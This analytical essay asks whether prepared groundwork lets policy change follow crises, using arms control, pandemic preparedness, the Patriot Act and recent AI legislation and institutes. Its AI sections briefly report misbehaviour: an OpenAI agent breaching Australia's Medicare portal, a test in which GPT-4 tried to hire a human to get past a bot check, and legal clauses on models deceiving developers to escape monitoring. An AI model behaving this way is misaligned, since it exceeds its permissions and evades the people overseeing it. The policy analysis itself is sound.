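The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. In 1992 Russia admitted that the Soviet Union had run a large secret weapons programme in breach of it. Government experts had already begun to study how to verify compliance, and eventually assessed 21 measures. Negotiations on a protocol opened in 1995. By March 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a complete text of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare sites such as vaccine plants and high-security laboratories, accept visits to some of them, and allow investigations of suspected violations.

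On 25 July 2001 the American delegate, Donald Mahley, told negotiators that his government could not support the text and that redrafting would not help. The Bush administration argued that a country could hide a weapons programme in a small laboratory or an ordinary drug factory. It said visits would therefore catch few cheats, but would expose companies' trade secrets and American research on defences. Supporters replied that declarations and visits would at least make cheating riskier and more expensive. The American objection had some technical merit, because the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. Several other governments also disliked parts of the draft, but the American refusal meant they did not have to say how strongly they objected.

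Eight weeks later, somebody began posting letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. Few focusing events could have suited a biological weapons treaty better, and the text was ready. But in December the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and it responded to the letters by spending far more on biodefence. The FBI eventually concluded that a scientist at an American army laboratory had sent the letters, and a protocol aimed at governments might not have stopped him.

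The other members could have adopted the protocol without the United States, as a group of states later did with the ban on cluster munitions, but they were used to working by consensus and chose not to. In 2022 the members set up a working group that took up verification again. If the group borrows from the 2001 text, historians may later describe the protocol as valuable early work.

### Covid-19 and the country that ranked first

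In October 2019, about two months before doctors identified Covid-19, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index, which ranked 195 countries by their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100, compared with an average of 40.2. NTI's launch statement, *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019), warned that every country had serious gaps.

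The United States then did badly. NTI's *Risky Business*, a commentary from the first months of the pandemic, noted that despite its high score the country ranked 175th for access to healthcare and scored zero for public confidence in government. It had done very well on laboratories, surveillance and trained epidemiologists. The index also used public information about national capacities, so it did not cover how individual states would carry out testing.

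Researchers soon compared many countries' scores with their deaths, and the early results counted against the index. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found that countries with higher scores had reported somewhat more deaths per million by July 2020, a correlation of 0.31. Once they adjusted for other differences between countries, the score did not predict deaths. The death rate was about 10 per cent higher for each extra percentage point of the population aged 65 or over. The score also did little to predict how quickly countries found their first case, which depended mostly on air travel from China.

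Reported deaths are a poor measure, however, because a country that tests few people will also report few deaths. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, conclude that the odd result came largely from misclassified deaths, older populations and earlier outbreaks. Peter Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that in the larger European Union countries and Britain, higher scores were associated with more deaths early in the pandemic, had no link to deaths by the end of 2020, and were associated with fewer deaths by July 2021.

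The most ambitious correction is by Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*. They used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, and adjusted for age with a simple ratio:

ratio = excess deaths ÷ sum over age groups of (American Covid-19 death rate × the country's population in that group)

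A country with a ratio of 2 lost twice as many people as it would have if each age group had died at the American rate. Across the 183 countries, the correlation between index scores and excess death rates was a weak 0.11 before the age adjustment and −0.39 after it, so better-prepared countries tended to lose fewer people than their age structure would suggest. Among countries with similar incomes, a score five points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. The world average ratio was 1.79.

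This finding depends on which estimates of excess deaths one uses. Many countries lack complete death records, so modellers have to estimate the missing deaths. Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle. When they substituted estimates from the World Health Organization (WHO) or The Economist, the index's overall link to lower deaths disappeared. Only one category kept its link, the "risk environment", which covers factors such as effective government and inequality. Some of the researchers worked for NTI and had reason to want the index to look useful, but they published this unfavourable check. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) also found that adjusting the data changed the result. Before adjustment, countries with higher scores tended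 to have slightly more deaths. Adjusting for incomplete data removed that tendency, and adjusting for age as well produced a modest link between higher scores and fewer deaths.

A high preparedness score may partly be a sign of wealth. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied 59 countries in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*. Higher scores went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the link weakened when they analyzed advanced and emerging economies separately. Advanced economies scored about ten points higher on average and had lower excess mortality in those two years. But splitting 59 countries into two groups makes a real effect easy to miss, and the sample leaves out most poor countries, where preparation varies most.

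Preparation probably saved some lives, but how many is very uncertain. The United States remains an outlier even on the most favourable figures. Ledesma and colleagues rank it 41st of 57 high-income countries, with the lowest ratio ranked first. They blame conflicting state rules, regulations that delayed testing, and mixed messages to the public. New Zealand, Australia and Iceland, which had lower preparedness scores, were among the best performers.

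Wilkinson and colleagues describe the international response as improvised. Governments argued about where the virus came from and who was to blame, expert advice became a partisan matter, and countries competed for vaccines. The WHO, already weak, could not compel anyone to cooperate. After more than three years of negotiation, the World Health Assembly adopted a Pandemic Agreement in 2025, but Wilkinson and colleagues find its provisions on fair access to vaccines and on funding missing or non-binding. Their emphasis on blame may partly reflect hindsight, since many governments blamed American banks in 2008 and still cooperated.

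### Vaccine research that did pay off

Research into respiratory syncytial virus, a common cause of lung infections in babies, was one kind of preparation for Covid-19 that worked extremely well. In 1966 a trial vaccine against the virus went badly wrong. Decades of research then led scientists in 2013 to a protein on the virus's surface that changes shape when the virus enters a cell. A vaccine works better if it trains the immune system to recognize the shape the protein has before entry.

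Scientists at the US National Institutes of Health and their partners studied MERS, a coronavirus discovered in 2012, as practice for a future pandemic. They found two small changes that hold its spike protein in the shape it has before the virus fuses with a cell. *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Design Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness* (Corbett, Edwards and colleagues, 2020) describes how the team used this work after the genetic sequence of SARS-CoV-2 became public on 10 January 2020. They added the same two changes to their vaccine design within 24 hours, production began within five days, and the first human trial started after 66 days.

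The early research cost little compared with what came later. Lalani, Nagar and colleagues (2023), in *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines*, count $337 million of directly relevant public spending between 1985 and 2019, about 1 per cent of the $31.9 billion total up to March 2022. Most of the rest of that total bought doses. The groundwork cost more than $337 million, because they also found $5.9 billion in indirectly related grants. Of the $337 million, $148 million went to a Zika vaccine, so much of the early money paid for a method that researchers could adapt.

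The vaccine designers could use their groundwork without the consent of a rival government. They needed money, factories and volunteers, and the American government was willing to buy doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Sharing those doses between countries required governments to agree, and it went badly.

### The Patriot Act

President Bush signed the USA Patriot Act on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the 11 September attacks. The law expanded the government's surveillance powers and its control over foreign money. Congress could move so quickly partly because officials and legislators had already tried to pass several of the main provisions.

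| Power | Earlier attempt | In the Patriot Act |
|---|---|---|
| Roving wiretaps, which follow a person and not a single telephone | The Clinton administration asked for looser rules in 1995 and 1996; Congress refused, then granted them for criminal cases in 1998 | Allowed in foreign intelligence cases too |
| Searching a property and telling the owner later | Part of a drug bill in 1999; dropped in 2000 after objections from left and right | Allowed in federal criminal cases generally |
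| Nationwide orders to record whom a person contacts online | Several proposals in 2000, none of which passed | Adopted |
| Treasury action against foreign banks suspected of money laundering | A House committee approved a bill in 2000, but it never reached a floor vote | Adopted, with additions |

Some of these proposals had already failed after a crisis. President Clinton asked for wider wiretap powers after the Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 people in April 1995, and again after a bomb went off at the Atlanta Olympics in July 1996. Both times, civil liberties groups and conservative Republicans who distrusted the federal police blocked the roving wiretaps. That resistance collapsed in 2001, and the Senate passed the final bill by 98 votes to 1.

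People still disagree about whether the law was good. Its defenders say that terrorism investigators needed powers which the police already had in drug cases. Critics point out that police have used the delayed-notice searches mostly in drug cases, which had nothing to do with the attacks. The money-laundering rules had much broader support, and only the banks and a few senators had stood in their way. The attacks made it possible to pass all of these measures. Congress set expiry dates for 16 of the surveillance provisions but made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

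An arms controller who keeps a draft treaty ready should therefore expect competition. After an AI disaster or a near-war, an interior ministry may well have a bill ready before the diplomats have a treaty.

### Agreements with little groundwork

It isn't hard to find agreements that followed a crisis or a sudden political opening with very little groundwork, though they ought to be rarer if groundwork matters. The 1963 hotline began as little more than an idea. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 took even less time. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, prepared his plan in secret over a few months and surprised the other delegations in November 1921 by naming the ships each country should scrap. They signed a treaty less than three months later, whereas the League's commission spent five years on a draft that was still incomplete.

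Another example comes from the same crisis as the Nunn-Lugar Act. On 27 September 1991, five weeks after the failed Moscow coup, President Bush announced that the United States would bring home or retire most of its short-range nuclear weapons. Gorbachev promised similar steps eight days later. The two governments withdrew thousands of weapons without a treaty, negotiations or inspectors. In 2013, the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons only 24 days after a sarin attack near Damascus, though the existing Chemical Weapons Convention helped.

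Other measures that look improvised drew on earlier work. On 28 September 2001, the UN Security Council ordered every state to cut off money to terrorists. Much of the resolution came from a 1999 convention that only four states had ratified.

| | Agreement or law followed | None followed |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial groundwork | IAEA Statute (1956); partial test ban (1963); Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968); ABM Treaty (1972); Chernobyl conventions (1986); Nunn-Lugar Act (1991); Open Skies (1992); Comprehensive Test-Ban Treaty (1996, not in force); Patriot Act (2001); UN resolution on terrorist finance (2001); Financial Stability Board (2009) | League disarmament conference (1932–34); test ban at the 1960 summit; compulsory reactor safety rules (1986); biological weapons protocol (2001); joint response to Covid-19 (2020); successor to New START (2026) |
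| Little groundwork | Washington Naval Treaty (1922); hotline (1963); short-range nuclear withdrawals (1991); Syrian chemical weapons plan (2013) | Baruch Plan (1946); Open Skies (1955); international rules after WannaCry (2017) |

Eleven of the 17 cases with groundwork ended in agreement (65 per cent), as did four of the seven without (57 per cent). This difference is too small to mean anything, because reclassifying one case would remove it. The 1992 Open Skies treaty inherited only a name and one idea from 1955, so one could reasonably count it among the cases without groundwork. Both proportions would then be 62.5 per cent.

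### Why the successes are easier to find

The cases in the table are not a fair sample, because people who write about preparation usually start from an agreement and look back for its origins. Social scientists call this selecting on the outcome. To see how it can mislead, suppose governments had 200 chances to control a dangerous technology with groundwork in place and 50 without, and succeeded one time in ten either way. They would sign 20 agreements with groundwork and five without. A historian who studied only those 25 agreements would find groundwork behind 80 per cent of them, even though it made no difference.

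Failed preparation also leaves fewer records. A foundation whose grantees helped pass a famous law has good reason to commission a history of its work, but an institute that closes rarely pays for one. Drafts that governments rejected in private may still be secret. People tend to remember the dramatic failures, like the Geneva conference held a few years before a world war. Hundreds of quieter ones have probably left little record.

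Hindsight also affects which early efforts we call forerunners. The 1958 idea for a hotline counts as one only because somebody later built a hotline. And advocates can describe any failure as groundwork for a success that hasn't happened yet, so without a time limit, no outcome could count against their argument. Open Skies, for example, looked like a failure for 34 years.

### Interests and the balance of power

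A sceptic could explain most of the cases in the table without mentioning preparation. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023), a study for the American research organisation CNA, deliberately includes failures. It compares Eisenhower's Open Skies offer, the pause in nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961, and an American-Soviet understanding about nuclear weapons in NATO that opened the way to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. McDonnell concludes that rivals are more likely to cooperate when neither expects to gain an advantage over the other, when leaders think years ahead, and when cheating is hard to hide.

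McDonnell's conditions fit many of the other cases. Every number in the League's convention would have changed the balance between France and Germany. Biological weapons are unusually easy to hide. A hotline helps both sides equally. But the withdrawals of 1991 fit less well, since neither government could check what the other had in its storage sites. Three cases are also too few to test three conditions, as his own mixed case suggests, since the testing pause held for nearly three years before it failed.

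Explanations based on governments' interests can also be circular. If a researcher infers what a government wanted from what it did, every agreement will seem to have served both sides. To avoid this, the researcher would have to establish each government's interests from documents written before the outcome. For example, the Soviet Union refused a partial test ban in 1962 and accepted one in 1963. To show that its interests had changed, a researcher would need evidence other than the fact that it signed.

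Interests also affect who prepares. If governments mostly write drafts where agreement is easy, as they did before Chernobyl, groundwork and agreement can occur together even if the groundwork contributes nothing. The interests of the main powers are therefore probably the better guide to whether they will sign anything. Groundwork has a clearer effect on how fast they finish and what the text contains.

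### What a better study would sample

Of the argument's three claims, the cases best support the claim that people reuse failed proposals. The evidence comes from documents in individual cases, not from the proportions in the table. These documents include the Western test ban draft that the negotiators in Moscow worked from, the clause on contaminated equipment that survived from the nuclear guidelines, and the proposals for surveillance powers that Congress had turned down before 2001.

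The evidence is weaker for the claim that a crisis leads people to act on what they have prepared. Crises clearly sped up several of the agreements, but very little followed the anthrax letters and Covid-19, despite a large amount of groundwork. Some agreements, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, came about without any one disaster prompting them.

The table gives least support to the claim that years of building competence and relationships help in a crisis, because almost every case in it involved experienced people. The League had five years of expert committees, the biological weapons negotiators had nearly ten, and Washington and Moscow had half a century of practice when they let New START lapse. The officials who improvised in 1991 and 2013 were experienced too. Experience may still be necessary, but this comparison cannot show that, since it was present in both successes and failures.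 Better evidence would come from crises that officials had to handle without experienced specialists, and nobody seems to have collected those.

A better study would choose its cases before looking at how they ended. It could take every nuclear accident, chemical attack and serious military near-miss since 1945, and ask researchers who didn't know the outcomes to record what groundwork existed the day before each one. Or it could follow every draft that governments submitted to the disarmament committee in Geneva from 1962 onwards and check what had happened to each after 30 years. McDonnell did part of this by listing all the significant American attempts at nuclear cooperation with a rival before choosing three. Wan and colleagues' list of 128 agreements would be unsuitable because it contains no failures.

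The Global Health Security Index comes closer to this design than anything in arms control. Its makers scored 195 countries before the pandemic, so nobody could choose the cases to fit the result. However, the studies by Ledesma and colleagues and by Jang and colleagues relied mainly on the 2021 edition, which came out during the pandemic. Ledesma's team got nearly identical results with the original edition.

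Arms control has far fewer cases. Suppose groundwork doubled the chance of agreement after a crisis from 20 to 40 per cent, which would be a very large effect. By the usual statistical standards, a study would need about 80 crises with groundwork and 80 without to have a good chance of detecting it. There have not been nearly that many nuclear crises, so researchers would have to combine them with chemical, medical and financial ones, or keep relying on documents from individual cases.

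## What AI governance has built, and what it has been used for

AI governance offers newer cases than arms control does. The best-known failed AI bill dates from 2024, and most of the alarming incidents date from 2026. Nobody knows yet how most of these cases will end, so they can't have been chosen for their outcomes.

### California's vetoed bill and its successor

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both of California's bills on catastrophic risks from AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later. Both deal with "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Staff analyses from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047* (2024) and *SB 53* (2025), describe what each bill would do.

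| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ calculations in training, at a cost above $100 million | More than 10²⁶ calculations; most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Required before training, including a way to shut the model down | The company publishes its own plan and must follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No such ban |
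| Outside audits | Required | None |
| Regulator | A new Board of Frontier Models | None; the state's emergency office receives reports |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |
| Cloud providers | Must check customers who could train a frontier model | No equivalent |
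| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected, but not contractors |
| CalCompute, a public computing cluster | Planned | Planned |

SB 53 clearly descends from SB 1047. Wiener introduced both bills, and two of the first bill's three sponsoring groups, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored the second. The committee's staff wrote that SB 53 drew inspiration from SB 1047, the European Union's AI Act and an expert report. Both bills also include CalCompute, an unusual feature. Both use the figure of 10²⁶ calculations, but this is weaker evidence of a link because President Biden had already used it in an executive order of October 2023.

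Newsom commissioned the expert report after his veto. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley. Early in 2025, before the group had finished, Wiener put forward the two least disputed parts of the old bill, CalCompute and whistleblower protections. He added the duties to publish safety plans and report incidents in July, after the group recommended transparency and incident reporting in its final report. The group also favoured independent evaluation, but legislators removed a provision that would have required audits from 2030 to satisfy the bill's opponents.

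Governor Newsom's stated objections to SB 1047 were a poor guide to what he would sign. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) complained that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. SB 53, which he later signed, still selects models by the computing power used to train them and puts most of its duties on the richest companies. The obligations changed far more than the coverage did.

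Companies had less to object to in SB 53 than in SB 1047. A statement from Wiener's office, published by the California State Senate, described SB 53 as turning voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law. The Chernobyl conventions did much the same with the nuclear agency's guidelines. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* noted that most of the companies already shared their safety policies, though inconsistently. Opponents had warned that SB 1047's liability rules would stifle small firms, and SB 53 had few provisions of that kind. Anthropic supported SB 53, while two trade groups still opposed it outright.

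Whether this was a success depends on what the first bill was meant to do. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) finds that the law requires companies to disclose their intentions but doesn't require anyone to verify that their precautions work. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. By October 2026, New York and Illinois had enacted similar laws, and Newsom had presented SB 53 as a model for other states, according to FPF's *California's SB 53*.

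No disaster occurred between Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and his signing of the later transparency law. The case is good evidence that people reuse failed proposals, and it counts against Friedman's view that only a crisis produces real change. Without SB 1047, Newsom would have had no obvious reason to convene his experts. Some transparency law might have passed anyway, since European rules and the companies' own promises also included transparency measures.

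### What Congress took from California

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of a federal AI bill. *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), from the Future of Privacy Forum, a research group, compares the draft point by point with the state laws and finds that its sections on frontier models follow them closely.

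The two sponsors revised the draft for seven weeks, according to a statement from Trahan that Capitol Releases published, and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk almost word for word as SB 53 does. Both definitions require more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Both also list murder, assault, extortion and theft "by false pretense" among the things a model might do without supervision, a match too specific to be a coincidence.

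The sponsors also moved closer to California's wording as they revised. Their July bill added the condition about a single incident and the case of a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, both of which were missing from the June draft. The sponsors may have taken the wording from New York or Illinois, whose legislators had borrowed from California.

The July bill would also require large developers to hire independent auditors every year, as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have done. The largest developers would also need a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their precautions are adequate. It is less certain that these provisions came from SB 1047, because Illinois already required audits and Virginia's legislature had considered licensing verifiers, so the sponsors could have found both ideas elsewhere.

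The July bill would have let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for 45 days. It would also have displaced SB 53, the state law it borrowed from. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53 first among the state laws that the bill's override clause was aimed at.

By December, Congress had three serious bills before it. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare a revised FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte no longer formally sponsors, with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a House discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

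- FRONTIER is the mildest, with no binding federal safety standards.
- MONITOR would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- SAFE would place government testers inside the companies, make developers liable for harm their models do to outsiders, and let the regulator require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The documented borrowing in the FRONTIER Act is from SB 53, so Congress has mostly reused the part of SB 1047's programme that survived in California. The power to block a model resembles SB 1047's ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, but this doesn't show that it was borrowed, because any legislator worried about dangerous models would consider such a power.

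None of the three is law. SAFE, which has one Republican backer, would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost at once but delay most of its other measures for 18 months. The three also face competing drafts, including a bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers, which Politico published in October. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that this bill was much weaker than FRONTIER and could forestall stronger rules while the policy window was open. Companies can prepare bills in advance as easily as campaigners can, and they usually have more money to promote them.

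### From research groups to government institutes

The organisations came from a small academic field. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, founded in 2005, housed the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Dafoe led. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, brought AI researchers and their critics together at Asilomar in California. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021. Its testing team examined GPT-4 before OpenAI released it and later became METR, an independent evaluator.

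Few governments employed anyone who could do such work when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The following April, Britain announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced models, chaired by Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. In his first progress report, that September, Hogarth named Christiano and Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who had taken part at Asilomar, to his advisory board and listed Christiano's testing team as a partner. Jade Leung, who had helped found the Centre for the Governance of AI and then worked at OpenAI, joined in October and became chief technology officer of the institute that grew out of the taskforce.

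In November 2023 Britain held the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks. Britain turned the taskforce into the first AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and advises on their dangers, and the United States announced its own. In April 2024 the Commerce Department appointed Christiano head of AI safety at the American institute. The Future of Humanity Institute closed the same month, after years of disputes with its university.

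These appointments are good evidence that the older groups supplied people. The evidence that they also supplied ideas is weaker. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, urged governments to learn to measure what AI systems can do. The institutes now do this, but ministers alarmed by ChatGPT could have had the same idea without the paper.

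The route from research to law is easier to document. California's committee staff explained how a model might escape control by describing a test, run by Christiano's team, in which GPT-4 tried to hire a human to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out. The staff also took their three categories of risk from the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley and Bengio chaired.

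Newcomers to AI safety did much of the political work. Hogarth and Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who helped to prepare the summit, had money, contacts and access to Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, but neither had spent a career in the field. Sunak wanted Britain to lead on AI safety and would probably have held a summit even without the older groups. But his officials would then have had to rely more on the companies to explain which tests mattered, even though the companies had a stake in which tests were chosen.

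### Renamed and redirected

In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would focus on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or free speech. The institute kept its staff and most of its technical programme. In June 2026 it was still publishing research, including a study with Oxford on how persuasive AI systems are.

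The American change went further. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety", and criticised earlier efforts to justify AI regulation on national security grounds. The centre was to be AI companies' main government contact for voluntary tests, and was also to assess foreign models. Its name has since changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

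The Commerce Department had created the institute by administrative decision, so a new administration could redirect it without asking Congress. Congress had created the old arms control agency by statute, and Graham credits that statute with the agency's recovery after the cuts of 1973. Tests of dangerous capabilities survived both name changes, which suggests that governments value the technical competence even when they dislike the founders' purpose.

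An institute can also give politicians a reason to wait. In his 2024 veto message, Newsom listed the US institute's work on guidance among the expert efforts already under way. The administration changed the institute's mission less than nine months later.

### Three tests in 2026

Three episodes in 2026 show which of these arrangements people turned to under pressure.

| Event | Existing body or contact used | What people improvised | Rule that followed |
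|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview (April) | The Commerce Department's export controls | A list of trusted users; approval of releases case by case | An executive order in June; an unpublished framework in August |
| An OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian Medicare portal (June) | None that warned the Australian government before September | Incident reports published by OpenAI | American instructions to report incidents; Australian measures still in preparation |
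| Weaknesses in widely used cryptography (December) | American and British security agencies; existing replacement standards | A joint announcement that withheld the methods | No new rule at the time of the announcement |

Anthropic judged that its new model, Mythos, was too good at hacking to release generally, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found a jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in detecting them.

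The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes what the government did next. In his order of 2 June, President Trump set up a voluntary framework and disclaimed any intention to license models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and a related model, Fable, and the public lost access to them. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. It received approval for a broad launch in July.

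Export controls already existed, so officials could use them immediately, but officials had no public procedure for deciding when a model was safe enough to release. Trump had repealed Biden's much milder order on AI in 2025, discarding some earlier groundwork, and his administration improvised stronger controls 17 months later. The Center for American Progress, which is close to the Democratic Party, accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate but objects mainly to the secrecy and the president's unchecked discretion.

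An OpenAI agent's breach of Australia's Medicare portal shows a gap in the rules. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the agent got into the portal in June and that the government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June.

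Australia had signed the Bletchley declaration, which imposes no duty to warn anyone. SB 53 was in force in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. It requires developers to report a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, though a separate clause covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a much greater risk of catastrophe. On the published facts, the breach probably fell outside both provisions. In the last round of amendments, legislators had limited several reportable incidents to cases of actual harm. Any report would have gone to a California office with no obligation to tell the Australian government.

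The 1986 convention on reporting nuclear accidents has a similar weakness. The July text of the FRONTIER Act seems intended to close the gap in SB 53. It counts any loss of control as a reportable incident, whether or not anyone is hurt.

**Cryptography.** The third episode went much better. In early December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), they told the US government first. The National Security Agency then urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer standards. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) that the US government had briefed Britain's cybersecurity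 agency, which confirmed the discovery was valid and saw no immediate threat.

The newer standards are the best example of groundwork in the AI record, though nobody created them with AI in mind. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology began asking for designs in 2016 because a future quantum computer might break existing codes, and it published the first three finished standards in August 2024. The new weaknesses do not affect these standards, so officials could recommend a tested replacement at once, and both companies moved their own switch forward to the first half of 2027.

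The companies also had people to call, because security agencies have long dealt with researchers who report flaws privately before publishing. Both sides knew roughly what to do. OpenAI had no comparable custom to follow when deciding whom to warn in Australia. It also had less incentive to report, since a company earns credit for reporting a flaw in somebody else's mathematics but risks punishment for disclosing its own agent's intrusion.

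### What followed the summer's incidents

The Medicare breach became a focusing event only when the public heard about it. On 15 September, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. The next day, a coalition wrote to the Senate asking for binding safety standards and compulsory independent audits. The letter, published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), cites the summer's incidents and several whistleblowers. The signatories already had their demands written, and they include the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode AI, two of the three sponsors of SB 1047.

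The White House acted before Congress did. On 29 September it unveiled an executive order and an accord with the industry, and the vice-president praised the choice to work with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" after meeting the heads of the largest companies (CBS News, 2026, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). The force adopted a charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and told the companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

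In December the task force set its most concrete requirement. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and have January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. California's legislators had dropped outside audits from SB 53 a year earlier, and the companies have now agreed to them.

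The crisis made action possible within weeks here, but it favoured the actor who could move without a vote, and a later president could abandon the resulting accord. The deadline also favours existing auditors, because nobody can build a competent testing organisation in a month. Those auditors may not be fully independent, since the companies choose and pay them.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Much of what outside evaluators know depends on people inside the companies who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gives both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

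OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

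Both accounts could be partly true. A company has to control who shares details of its unreleased models, and a researcher who works with an outside evaluator has to share some of those details. Unless outsiders know what these three people shared, they cannot tell whether it went beyond what their jobs required.

The three belonged to a close network. In July 2025 they co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper on monitoring AI systems by reading their written reasoning, with a group that included METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Such friendships let an evaluator learn quickly that something is wrong. But the friendships did not protect the researchers' jobs, and colleagues who stayed may now hesitate before calling an evaluator. Like the Soviet delegates at Pugwash, such researchers are useful to outsiders only while their own side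 trusts them. Written rules on what staff may tell an auditor would make this contact less dependent on personal trust, and the new audits will need such rules anyway.

### Talks with Chinese scientists

Americans and Chinese began unofficial talks on AI before the recent alarm. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University started a dialogue on AI and national security in 2019. In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that staff from OpenAI and Anthropic had met Chinese experts privately in Geneva twice in 2023.

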